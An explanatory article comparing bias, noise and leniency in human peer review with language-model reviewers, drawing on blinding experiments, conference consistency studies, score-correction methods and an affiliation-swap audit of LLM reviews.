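# Are AI reviewers less biased than human peer reviewers?

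## The claim, the terms and the bias of human reviewers

In peer review, experts in a field judge a piece of research before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. A journal editor turns away manuscripts that plainly do not fit and sends the rest to referees, often two or three. Each referee writes a report and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then decides, usually following their advice. The earliest record of an editor doing something like this dates from 1665, but outside refereeing became common only in the mid-twentieth century.

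Much of the research on AI reviewers comes from computer science, which relies heavily on conferences. A big conference handles thousands of papers on a single timetable. Reviewers give each paper a numerical score and written comments, the authors may reply, and an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers) recommends a decision. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the 2021 scale ran from 1 to 10, with 6 just above the acceptance threshold and 5 just below it.

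Authors rarely learn who reviewed their paper, but reviewers may know who wrote it. In single-blind review, the reviewer sees the authors' names and institutions. In double-blind review, neither side is told who the other is, and authors have to remove identifying details from the manuscript, although a reviewer may still guess who they are from the topic or find the paper online.

Peer review is under strain. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and that more than half of researchers in a recent survey had used AI tools while reviewing. The obvious attractions of AI are speed and relief for tired reviewers, but publishers, editors and conference chairs have also argued that it would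 make reviewing fairer.

### How a language model comes to write a review

Developers train a large language model (LLM) on a huge body of text to predict the next piece of text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and shapes how it answers. In one common method, human annotators compare several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the model towards answers of that kind. The model's answers come to reflect the annotators' tastes and the company's rules. Verma found that OpenAI's models leaned strongly towards caring, tolerance and benevolence, which suit an assistant better than a reviewer who must turn papers away.

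To get a review, someone gives the model the text of a manuscript and instructions, often the venue's own reviewer guidelines. The model then writes comments and scores, choosing each piece of text partly at random, so the same paper can receive different reviews on different runs. The procedure doesn't require the authors' names, so whoever runs the model can include or remove them.

Verma's team asked six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, to review 137 anonymised manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using prompts built from that conference's guidelines. Each model wrote three separate reviews of each manuscript and scored it from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Four models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter.

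That failure is striking, but it isn't evidence of bias towards any author, since the models did not know who the authors were. People use "bias" for several different faults in a reviewer, and a system can have one badly without having another.

### Bias, noise, leniency and quality

Suppose two papers are equally good, and an ideal reviewer would give each a 6 out of 10. Paper A comes from a famous university and Paper B from a little-known one. Three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, score both papers. Then someone swaps the names and affiliations on the title pages, and the three score the papers again with no memory of the first round.

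| Reviewer | Paper A, famous university | Paper B, unknown university | Paper A, now "unknown" | Paper B, now "famous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Chloe | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Ana is biased because she gives two extra points to whichever paper carries the famous university's name. Reviewer bias here means systematically failing to apply the same evaluation criteria in the same way to every submission.

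Ben is noisy. His scores vary for reasons unrelated to the authors, so over many papers they would favour no one in particular. Noise is this kind of variation between judgements of the same paper. It can still hurt an individual author, whose paper may be rejected because Ben reviewed it on a bad day.

Chloe is lenient, meaning she generally scores papers more highly than they deserve. She treats the two universities identically, so she is not biased between them, but an editor who relied on her would accept far too many papers.

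In the first round Ana and Ben gave exactly the same scores, so a single pair of judgements cannot separate bias from noise. That requires either swapping the names or collecting a large sample. Bias and noise also need different remedies. Averaging over ten reviewers like Ben removes most of the noise, but averaging over ten like Ana leaves the bias unchanged.

Bias is a separate matter from the quality of a review. A reviewer could give both papers a 6 every time and still miss the same faulty statistical test in each. Human reviewers do miss such errors. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a medical manuscript. Reviewers caught two on average, and 16% caught none.

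### Three versions of the claim

With those distinctions in hand, "AI reviewers are less biased" splits into three claims that evidence could support or refute separately.

The identity claim is that an AI reviewer reacts less than a human to who the author is. A human referee may be competing with the authors, may owe them a favour, or may want a job in their department. A language model has no rivals and no career, and its operator can withhold the authors' names. Porsdam Mann and colleagues read early studies as suggesting that AI assistance can reduce certain biases. They add that models' command of many languages might reduce bias against non-native English speakers, since people rate identical science lower when the English sounds foreign. Li, Zhao and Sun, writing in *New Biotechnology* in 2026, go further and call AI a "less biased ad hoc reviewer". They tested three models on 763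 preprints and 12 grant proposals, but their main findings concern how generous the models were and what they commented on. On the grant proposals, the models' scores clustered between 3.2 and 3.8 on a four-point scale, against a human average of 2.5. These scores show leniency but don't measure whether the models treat famous and unknown authors alike.

The identity claim needs two qualifications. First, an AI reviewer with no motive to favour anyone may still have learned to do so, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues themselves list the reproduction of biases in the training data among the risks. Second, hiding names also works with human reviewers, so if the AI's advantage comes from not seeing the title page, it should be compared with human reviewers who have not seen it either.

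The consistency claim is that AI reviewers disagree with one another, or with themselves, less than people do. Verma found publishers, editors and conference chairs promising consistency as well as lack of bias. When Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed the direct evidence, they found only one study, by Liang and colleagues in 2024. For papers submitted to *Nature* journals, the points raised by GPT-4 overlapped with those of an individual human reviewer by 30.9%, compared with 28.6% between two human reviewers. For ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, the figures were 39.2% and 35.3%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other, but these figures don't measure how well a model agrees with itself.

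Consistency is also easy to achieve in useless ways. Ana, in the example, is perfectly consistent in her favouritism. Any two of the models that accepted nearly everything in Verma's test would almost always make the same decision.

The correction claim is that bias is easier to find and fix in an AI system than in a person. A researcher can submit one manuscript to a model under a hundred different names, check whether the score changes, and then adjust the instructions or the scores. For reasons like these, some argue that algorithms are easier to correct than people. This could be true even if AI reviewers start out more biased than people, so evidence for it cannot replace evidence on the identity claim.

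### What a famous name is worth to human reviewers

All three claims are comparisons, so they need a human benchmark. The most vivid one comes from *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), which used a single finance manuscript by two real co-authors. Vernon Smith won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both also co-wrote *Nobel and novice*. They worked at the same institute, so affiliation could not explain any difference. No version of the manuscript was online.

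The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* sent invitations to 3,299 researchers and received 534 reports. For the central comparison, the invitations included no author's name. Reviewers who agreed then received the manuscript with Smith, Inoua or no one named as the corresponding author, and the versions were otherwise identical.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
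|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

For the same text, the gap between the newcomer and the laureate is nearly 43 percentage points, made up of a penalty of about 17 points for being unknown and a bonus of about 26 for being famous. The first round mattered because 93% of the papers that got past it at this journal had gone on to be published. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more willing to agree that the data supported the paper's conclusions.

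The penalty looks smaller in ordinary practice. In other groups, the invitation email named an author, and researchers who agreed to review knowing that it was Inoua were milder than those who had agreed without knowing the author's name. With that self-selection included, the newcomer's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though the laureate's advantage remained. This is also one paper in one field, with about as extreme a contrast in fame as economics can offer, so 43 points is not a good estimate of the typical effect of a name.

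Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which reviewers knew Smith's earlier work and assumed that this paper was good too. The reports were anonymous, so nobody could curry favour with Smith, and few of the 534 reviewers are likely to have known him personally. If the explanation is right, the bias came from what reviewers had read and heard about an author, and had little to do with rivalry or self-interest. This matters for the identity claim because a language model is also trained on a great deal of text, so it could pick up the same bias.

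More ordinary degrees of prestige also matter. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the programme committee of a conference on web search and data mining into two groups. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not. Seeing them multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for a famous author, 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company. If a paper had a 50% chance of a positive recommendation from a blind reviewer, these increases would raise it to about 62%, 61% and 68% respectively. However, reviewers had bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names bid differently, so some of the effect may come from which reviewers read which papers.

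*The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports the older classic, a randomised trial at the *American Economic Review* that ran for two years and covered 1,498 papers. According to *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing* (Snodgrass, 2006), an editorial assistant blinded every other manuscript to arrive by removing the name and affiliation and checking the first page for other clues. Referees were harsher when they did not know the author, and acceptance rates fell. They fell mainly for authors at universities just below the top and authors outside academia, while authors at the very top universities, colleges and low-ranked universities were largely unaffected.

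Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, reworks Blank's figures. Under single-blind review, authors from the top 20 universities had an acceptance rate 13.5 percentage points above everyone else's. Under double-blind review the gap was still 11.5 points, so hiding the names removed only about a seventh of it. A raw gap in acceptance rates can therefore be a misleading measure of bias, because the rest could reflect better papers, or referees who recognised the work anyway.

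After the trial, the board of the American Economic Association's journal voted for double-blind review. Laband's *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* quotes Orley Ashenfelter, who attributed the vote to Blank's results even though he thought them ambiguous about the nature of any bias. In 2011 the association announced that it would abandon the policy. According to Tomkins and colleagues, it cited the difficulty of keeping authors anonymous and the loss of information useful to reviewers, such as possible conflicts of interest.

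### Gender

The evidence on gender is much less clear. *Peer review and gender bias* (Squazzoni, Bravo and colleagues, 2021), the largest study, used records from 145 journals, with about 1.7 million authors and 740,000 referees. Akst, in *No Gender Bias in Peer Review*, reports that it covered nearly 350,000 papers from three big publishers. The researchers looked for bias at several stages, including the editor's choice of referees and the referees' recommendations, and found no systematic disadvantage for women. If anything, manuscripts by women, alone or as co-authors, did slightly better, with some variation between fields.

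The data are observational, and the phys.org report *Peer review process unlikely to be primary cause* (2021) points out that the researchers did not try to measure the quality of the manuscripts. If women submitted better papers on average, equal treatment would have given them a bigger lead than they got, and if they submitted weaker ones, the journals were favouring them. The study is therefore good evidence that these journals did not reject women's papers more often, but weaker evidence that reviewers applied the same criteria to everyone.

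Smaller studies have found mixed results. Fox and Paine (2019), in *Gender differences in peer review outcomes and manuscript impact at six journals*, analysed more than 23,000 ecology and evolution manuscripts. Papers with a female first author were as likely as others to be sent for review, but they then received slightly worse scores and were rejected more often. This seems to be partly because men and women take different roles as authors. Blank found no significant difference between men and women in the effect of blinding. Tomkins and colleagues estimated that visible names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 0.78 for papers with a female author. This effect was not statistically significant alone, but it was when they pooled it with earlier experiments.

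Reviews of this literature also disagree. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*, from 2017, describes the evidence as mixed but overwhelmingly pointing to systemic bias against women in publishing. Snodgrass cites an older meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments in which people rated identical work under a man's or a woman's name. The average difference was negligible. Any general effect of gender on human reviewers therefore seems small compared with the effect of fame, so an AI reviewer that showed no gender bias would not obviously be an improvement on people.

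### How much is chance

Human reviewing is very noisy, and the evidence for this is better than for almost anything else in this area. In 2021 the chairs of NeurIPS duplicated a random 10% of submissions and sent the two copies to separate committees, neither of which knew about the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees reached opposite decisions on 203 (23%) of the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out.

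Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 of them, or 35.1%. The real committees' 23% disagreement rate was therefore about a third of the way from pure chance to perfect agreement. About half (50.6%) of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. A similar experiment in 2014, with 166 papers, gave much the same result.

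Reviewing at NeurIPS was double-blind, so open favouritism towards known names cannot explain much of this disagreement. Some of it is carelessness or luck, as when one committee spotted a flaw in a proof that the other had missed. But when the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. Even co-authors, asked to rank papers they had written together, disagreed about a third of the time. Part of what looks like noise is honest disagreement about what makes research valuable. An AI reviewer that eliminated it would replace many tastes with one, which would not obviously be an improvement.

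Disagreement between committees does not seem to have increased since then, although the evidence is less direct. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used a statistical model of 134,912 public reviews to estimate that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. Huang checked the model against the NeurIPS experiment and found that it somewhat overstated reviewers' consistency, so the true rate of disagreement may be higher.

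Given noise on this scale, a famous study of prestige bias may have measured chance as much as prestige. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and unimpressive institutions. Three were spotted. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for "serious methodological flaws". But the study had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under their original names. At NeurIPS, half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try with no change of name. For the papers chosen for the most prominent presentation slots, the other committee would have made a different choice 89% of the time, the same rate as eight out of nine. The comparison is loose, since those slots went to only about 3% of papers.

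Noise also makes human bias hard to detect. Huber and colleagues needed 3,299 invitations to test two names on one manuscript. Experimenters can run a model as often as they like, so they can detect effects far too small to show up in a study of people. When an audit of AI reviewers reports a statistically significant preference, the size of the effect needs comparing with the human figures.

### Does prestige carry real information?

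The deepest disagreement is over whether it is wrong for a reviewer to consider who wrote a paper. Researchers at leading universities may, on average, do better work. If so, a referee with two hours and a difficult paper might reasonably treat the author's name as a clue to the paper's quality. Economists call this statistical discrimination, as distinct from preference for one group or dislike of another. According to a retrospective study that Snodgrass cites, *The Physical Review* accepted 91% of papers from the foremost physics departments between 1948 and 1956, and 72% of those from other universities. Either bias or better physics from the foremost departments could explain that gap.

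Uchida has come closest to separating the two. At Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, she randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see author names or not, and gave each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw the names and two who didn't. Five years later she looked up where each paper had appeared and how often other researchers had cited it.

Papers from top-20 institutions were later cited about 33 times on average, against about 20 for papers from lower-ranked institutions. Reviewers scored the top-20 papers 0.79 points higher on a ten-point scale when they saw names and 0.54 points higher when they didn't, so part of the gap came from the work itself. The difference between those two gaps is only marginally significant. Blinding had a clearer effect for students, cutting their disadvantage in scores by more than 60% and nearly eliminating a 12-percentage-point gap in acceptance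 rates.

Scores predicted citations equally well whether or not reviewers saw the authors' names, and Uchida could rule out an average loss of more than about five citations per paper from choosing papers blind. This result is telling because Cosyne reviewers see only an abstract and a two-page summary. If names ever help a reviewer, they ought to help when there is so little else to go on.

Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Famous authors may attract them for the same reason that they attract kind reviews, which would make names look more useful than they are and so strengthen her conclusion. A better objection is that the data come from a single conference, which accepted about 60% of submissions. Names might be more or less useful at a venue that accepts one paper in twenty.

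In a second experiment, Uchida also asked reviewers to predict how well submissions would do. Students received lower scores partly because reviewers were too pessimistic about their papers, but mostly because of other considerations, mainly an expectation that students would give worse talks. Reviewers' beliefs about the quality of the papers did not explain the penalty for a lower-ranked institution. The unexplained penalty was consistent with a simple preference for prestigious institutions.

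Under the definition of bias used here, a reviewer who adds a point for a famous university is biased even if papers from famous universities are better on average, because the review criteria are about the paper. An editor who only wants to pick the papers that people will cite might not accept that definition. At Cosyne, at least, showing reviewers the authors' names would not have helped such an editor.

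## Two early systems trained on conference reviews

Researchers were training software on conference reviews well before language models could write a passable one. Two systems from that period used similar data for very different purposes. One learned to predict the score reviewers would give a paper, while the other addressed a particular way in which reviewers contradict each other.

### Predicting the reviewers' score

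In 2021 a team of researchers described a small neural network trained on about 3,300 papers from a 2018 conference on wireless communications and from ICLR in 2018 and 2019. Training adjusted the network's internal weights to bring its outputs closer to the papers' actual review outcomes. The researchers wanted to know how closely software could approximate reviewers' judgements, and whether the attempt would expose biases in those judgements. They did not propose to replace reviewers.

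The network received only superficial information about each paper. For the wireless papers, the input recorded which of the 20,000 most frequent words appeared. For the ICLR papers, it covered 2,000 words, each weighted by how distinctive it was of the paper. The team added scores from standard readability formulas, the length of the text, the file size and the ratio of text to images. The input omitted word order, so the network could not have distinguished a sound proof from the same words in random order.

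For the wireless conference, the network learned to predict acceptance or rejection. For ICLR, the team found no pattern linking the text to the final decisions, so it trained the network to predict the reviewers' average score instead. On ICLR papers not used in training, half of the predictions were within 0.79 points of the true average on a ten-point scale, and three-quarters were within 1.2.

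Part of that accuracy is easy to achieve because reviewers rarely use the whole scale. If nearly every paper averages between 4 and 7, always guessing 5.5 will rarely be off by more than 1.5. The team's naive baseline similarly gave every paper the median score from the training set. The network beat it, but the baseline's errors were small too.

The team offered two explanations for the odd finding that word lists and page lengths predicted anything. Careless presentation may go with careless research, in which case surface features are a reasonable stand-in for quality and an editor could use them to screen out weak submissions. Alternatively, typos and clumsy layout may give reviewers a bad first impression that affects how they judge the science. The network would then have learned the reviewers' bias, and would be better used to warn authors before they submit. Authors who don't write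 in their first language would probably benefit most.

The correlation fits both explanations equally well. Separating them would require sending reviewers tidy and untidy versions of the same research, much as Huber and colleagues did with a famous and an unknown name. The network may also have partly learned which kinds of work were in fashion, since words reveal a paper's topic, and "imagenet", "gpu" and "github" were among the strongest signals for ICLR.

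To find out what drove individual predictions, the team made small changes to a paper's features and observed how the predicted score changed. For one accepted ICLR paper, a large number of difficult words raised the score and a low page count lowered it. For another paper, the absence of the word "decoding" lowered the score. The team attributed this to overfitting, meaning the network had learned a chance pattern in its training papers that would not hold for others.

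More worryingly, certain first names in a paper raised the prediction in an early version with badly chosen settings. This isn't good evidence that reviewers favoured those people. With so many words and so few papers, some names will match high scores by chance, and the team again blamed overfitting. Names can also reveal the outcome, since conferences add authors' names to accepted papers for publication, though the team says it removed such later additions from its data. Still, the network used names without being instructed to consider them.

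Machine learning is also, in the team's words, "inherently conservative", a problem that better settings would not fix. If papers from some country used to be weak but have since improved, a network trained on the old reviews may still mark them down. The old reviews also over-represent some reviewers' tastes. In one survey, the United States supplied 32.9% of all reviews but 25.4% of published articles. The software could also influence human reviewers, because someone whose software keeps flagging typos may start to care more about them.

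### Generated reviews and non-native authors

*Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (Yuan, Liu and Neubig, 2021) describes a more ambitious system, trained on human reviews, that picked out important sentences from a machine-learning paper and then wrote a review. It summarised papers well but asked an average of only 0.32 questions per review, compared with 2.04 for human reviewers. It also overused clichés such as "The paper is well-written and easy to follow", which appeared for more than 10% of the papers in the training data and in more than 90% of the generated reviews.

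To look for bias, Yuan and colleagues split 875 test papers into 651 "native" and 224 "non-native" ones, based on the authors' names and institutions. They measured how often reviews were positive about each aspect of a paper, such as clarity or originality, and calculated the relative gap between the two groups. They then compared the gap in the generated reviews with that in the human reviews of the same papers.

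Compared with human reviews, the generated reviews showed a gap in favour of native over non-native authors that was 13.3 percentage points smaller for clarity but 18.7 points larger for originality. The smaller clarity gap may not reflect fairer judgement, since a system that calls nearly every paper well written will narrow the gap without assessing the writing. The originality result is harder to dismiss. Yuan and colleagues concluded that developers should remove such biases before anyone uses a system like this.

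They also warned that a gap between groups does not prove bias, because they could not control for the quality of the papers. The conferences had accepted 66.5% of the native papers and 50% of the others. Using the same papers for both sets of reviews helps somewhat, because it shows that the system judged the originality of the non-native papers more harshly than people had. It doesn't show which judgment was more accurate. The sorting was also crude, because it relied on a genealogy website to guess where an author came from.

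A second comparison points the other way. Both the human reviewers and the system preferred papers that had already appeared online with their authors' names. The humans' preference could reflect favouritism towards people they recognised, but the system had no access to the names. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these papers were probably better, since many may have been rejected and revised before. The system may also have learned from past reviews to favour the topics that well-known groups work on.

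### Reviewers who weigh the criteria differently

The other early system addresses a different problem. Conferences often ask reviewers to score criteria such as novelty and soundness separately, then give an overall score. Two reviewers can agree that a paper is highly novel but not well tested, yet one recommends acceptance and the other rejection because they disagree about how much novelty should count. In 2015, Carole Lee named this uneven weighting commensuration bias.

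Differences in how reviewers weigh novelty against thorough experiments are hard to classify as either bias or noise. Each reviewer may be consistent, and the disagreement has nothing to do with who the authors are. But the result depends on which reviewers a paper happens to get, and a novel but imperfect paper suffers whenever its reviewers care mostly about thorough experiments.

One remedy is to tell reviewers how to combine the criteria. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried this in 2013, hoping to favour exciting papers over safe ones. It told reviewers to give a strong accept to any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on some criterion and did not score 1 on any. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) points out that a clearly written but boring paper could qualify, and that many reviewers ignored the instructions. It proposes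 learning the rule from the reviews instead.

Write xᵢₐ for the criterion scores that reviewer i gives paper a, yᵢₐ for the overall score, and f for a single mapping from criterion scores to overall score that will stand for the whole community. The method chooses the f that makes this loss as small as possible:

L(p,q) = [ Σᵢ ( Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|^p )^(q/p) ]^(1/q)

The inner sum measures how far f misses the overall scores of one reviewer, and the outer sum combines the reviewers. A larger p makes one big miss count for more than several small ones. A larger q gives more influence to the reviewers whom f fits worst. When p and q are both 1, the loss is the total of all the misses. The only restriction on f is that it must be monotonic, meaning that a paper that scores at least as high as another on every criterion cannot receive a lower overall score.

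Suppose six reviewers each read one of two papers, and all six give a 9 for novelty and a 5 for soundness.

| Paper | Novelty | Soundness | Overall scores | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 | 5 | 8, 7, 7 | 7.3 | 7 |
| D | 9 | 5 | 7, 3, 3 | 4.3 | 7 |

Unluckily for Paper D, two of its reviewers care mainly about soundness. With p = q = 1, the method chooses the value of f(9, 5) with the smallest total difference from the six reviewers' scores. For a value of 7, the total is 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 9. For the average of the six scores, about 5.8, it is 11.3, and for a value of 3 it is 17. The method therefore chooses the median, 7, which becomes the overall score in all six reviews.

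A seventh review scores Paper E at 9 for novelty, 6 for soundness and only 5 overall. Paper E has the same novelty score as the other two and a higher soundness score, so f(9, 6) cannot be lower than f(9, 5). Setting both values to 7 gives a total miss of 11, compared with 13 for setting both to 5, so the method raises the seventh reviewer's overall score from 5 to 7.

### Choosing the loss with axioms

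Developers usually choose p and q by checking which values give the most accurate predictions. Peer review has no correct answers to check against, so Noothigattu and colleagues borrowed an approach from voting theory and looked for values that satisfy some basic requirements, or axioms. They stated the axioms for a simplified case in which every reviewer reviews every paper and all reviewers agree on the criterion scores.

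The consensus axiom requires that if all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the paper keeps that score. Efficiency requires that a paper not end up with a lower result than another if its overall scores are at least as high at every position when both papers' scores are sorted from highest to lowest. Strategyproofness means that reviewers cannot pull the results closer to their own opinions by misreporting those opinions.

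Seemingly sensible losses break these axioms. If two reviewers score a paper 1 and 0, the method settles on 0.5 for any q above 1. The first reviewer can raise the result to 1, their true score, by reporting a 2 instead. With p = 2 and q = 1, a paper with scores of 2, 0 and 0 can get 0.25 while a paper with scores of 1, 0 and 0 gets 0.30, which violates efficiency. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that p = q = 1 is the only choice that satisfies all three axioms. In their simplified setting, it gives each paper its median score (the lower of the two middle values if the number of reviewers is even), and reviewers can't shift a median in their favour by exaggerating.

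Noothigattu and colleagues then applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI, another large AI conference, held in 2017. If the conference had accepted the same number of papers by corrected score, 79.2% of the 649 accepted papers would have stayed and roughly 135 would have been replaced. The researchers think the new list would be better because it reflects the community's opinion. They argue this from principle, since they had no independent measure of which papers were good. The community can also be wrong, and the shared mapping will then override the occasional reviewer who was right.

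### The correction in use

*Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence*, by Gouk and Shah, reports that AAAI used the method in the final decision phase of its 2022 conference. Reviewers had scored 5,127 papers on eight criteria. Gouk and Shah call two reviews strongly inconsistent if one scores at least as high as the other on every criterion, and higher on at least one, but has a lower overall score. The seventh review in the example above is strongly inconsistent with four of the other six. Their broader category of inconsistent pairs also includes reviews whose criterion scores differ in the same way but whose overall scores are equal, and reviews with identical criterion scores but different overall scores.

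Of about 73 million pairs of reviews, 11.5% were inconsistent and 3.9% strongly so, according to the abstracts of the Peer Review Congress (2022). The correction was designed to remove every inconsistency, so the fact that none remained does not show whether the decisions improved. The corrected score differed from the reviewer's own by at least 2 points out of 10 in 177 reviews, under 1% of the total, and by 7 points in the worst case. The organisers used the corrected scores as a warning and alerted the area chairs for those papers.

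In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) criticize the method in ways that make this restraint look wise. One objection is that the median gives a paper with overall scores of 8, 8, 3 and 8 the same result as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8, although any editor would prefer the second. They prove that any method that always separates such papers, respects consensus and responds smoothly to the scores will give reviewers a reason to misreport.

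Their more damaging objection is to the simplifying assumption that reviewers agree on the criterion scores. Real reviewers disagree about these too, and when they do, none of the three axioms holds as stated, whatever the values of p and q. Barceló and colleagues could make consensus and efficiency hold by rewording them, but not strategyproofness. A small change in a score can also change the result abruptly. In the example, the seventh reviewer's overall 5 became a 7 because Paper E's soundness score was above 5. If that score had been slightly below 5, the overall score would have stayed at 5. A tiny change in one paper's scores can even change the result of an unrelated paper, although the tool is meant to make reviewing less arbitrary.

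The underlying problem remains. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) used a newer method to estimate a community mapping from criterion scores to overall scores for ICLR 2026. They then measured how far each overall score was from the one implied by the reviewer's own criterion scores. The median distance was 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and 1% of reviews were off by more than 3 points. Reviewers could choose only even numbers, so a reviewer whose criterion scores implied a 5 had to enter a 4 or a 6. This rounding must account for some of the typical distance, but the larger distances are harder to explain this way.

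In a simplified model that accepts the papers with the highest average scores, replacing every overall score with the one implied by the community's weighting of the criteria would change about 16% of decisions. Kitch and Shah caution that area chairs don't decide by averages alone, and that a reviewer may have a good reason to depart from that weighting, such as a concern the criteria don't cover. They also tested reviews written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o combined the criteria more consistently than Llama did, and more like people do, so replacing people with a model does not alone settle how to weigh novelty against soundness.

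The 2021 network was trained to predict reviewers' verdicts, including any favouritism in them. The shared mapping corrects only inconsistency in how reviewers turn criterion scores into an overall score, and does not change the criterion scores themselves. Suppose Ana, who gave the famous university two extra points, had to score novelty and soundness separately and added those points to novelty. The mapping would count them like any other novelty points, and the famous university would keep its advantage.

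## Changing the author's university on machine-learning papers

Yuan and colleagues had to compare different papers by native and non-native authors. An identity audit avoids this problem by giving a model the same paper several times, changing only the stated author or affiliation, and comparing the scores. If changing the affiliation changes the scores, the model has an affiliation bias.

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) ran such an audit on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, taking six accepted and six rejected papers from each of 21 subfields. They asked nine language models to review every paper and rate it from 1 to 10. The prompt contained an instruction to be "extremely selective and critical" and the full paper, with one author's name and institution below the title.

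### One paper, 32 author lines

The team chose eight highly ranked institutions, including MIT, Cambridge, ETH Zurich and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, including Rostock in Germany, Savannah State in the United States, Lagos in Nigeria and Gondar in Ethiopia. They paired each institution with one male and one female name common in its country. Every paper therefore had 16 versions attributed to higher-ranked institutions and 16 to lower-ranked ones, giving 256 possible comparisons between the two groups.

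Any difference in score between the 32 versions of a paper must come from the author line, because the rest of the text is identical. The paper's quality, topic and style are the same in every version, and so is any exposure the model had to the paper during training. Chance in the writing of the review can't explain a difference either, because the models always chose the most probable next piece of text.

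However, the name and country in the author line change along with the university, so the overall gap mixes the effects of all three. For example, "Olivia Johnson" of MIT becomes "Tariro Ndlovu" of Midlands State University in Zimbabwe. Comparisons within a country use the same names for both universities, and they show that the university clearly matters by itself. QwQ 32B, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before answering, rated 72 papers higher when they were attributed to MIT than to Savannah State, and 22 lower. For GPT-4o Mini, the figures were 51 and 13.

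A university's country or name may matter too. In Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's reviews, Rostock won 11.5% of its comparisons with the higher-ranked institutions, while Gondar and Midlands State won about 6%. But Rostock may also have a better reputation than those two.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these influences using job, loan and grant applicants instead of papers. Four models scored otherwise identical applicants from four universities, one prestigious and one little-known in both the United States and Latin America. On a ten-point scale, prestige added 0.19 points and being in the United States added 0.13. In a related experiment, whether names were English, Latin American or Arabic made no significant difference.

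### Hard and soft ratings

Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured each model's verdict in two ways. Write p for the paper, m for the author line, c for the review comments and r for the rating. The hard rating r̂ is the single number that the model outputs, together with its comments ĉ, when it always takes the most probable option:

(r̂, ĉ) = argmax P(r, c | p, m)

Before a model outputs a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number. The soft rating is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities once the comments are in place:

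soft rating = Σ r × P(r | ĉ, p, m), for r from 1 to 10

Suppose a model reviews one paper with three different author lines and gives these invented probabilities:

| Author line | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | Hard rating | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-ranked university | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Higher-ranked university X | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 6 | 6.20 |
| Higher-ranked university Y | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 6 | 6.02 |

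University X's soft rating is 5 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.60 + 7 × 0.30 = 6.20. All three hard ratings are 6, so comparing them gives only ties. X and Y both have higher soft ratings than the lower-ranked university, and the audit would count each as one win, although X's lead is ten times as large as Y's.

### How often the higher-ranked university won

All nine models favoured higher-ranked universities more often than lower-ranked ones, for both accepted and rejected papers. The table shows results for six of the models on accepted papers, as percentages of all comparisons. The remaining comparisons were ties.

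| Model | Hard: higher-ranked wins | Hard: lower-ranked wins | Soft: higher-ranked wins | Soft: lower-ranked wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 68.6 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 1.1 | 56.8 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 | 9.4 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 | 9.8 | 49.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3 | 6.2 | not reported | not reported |
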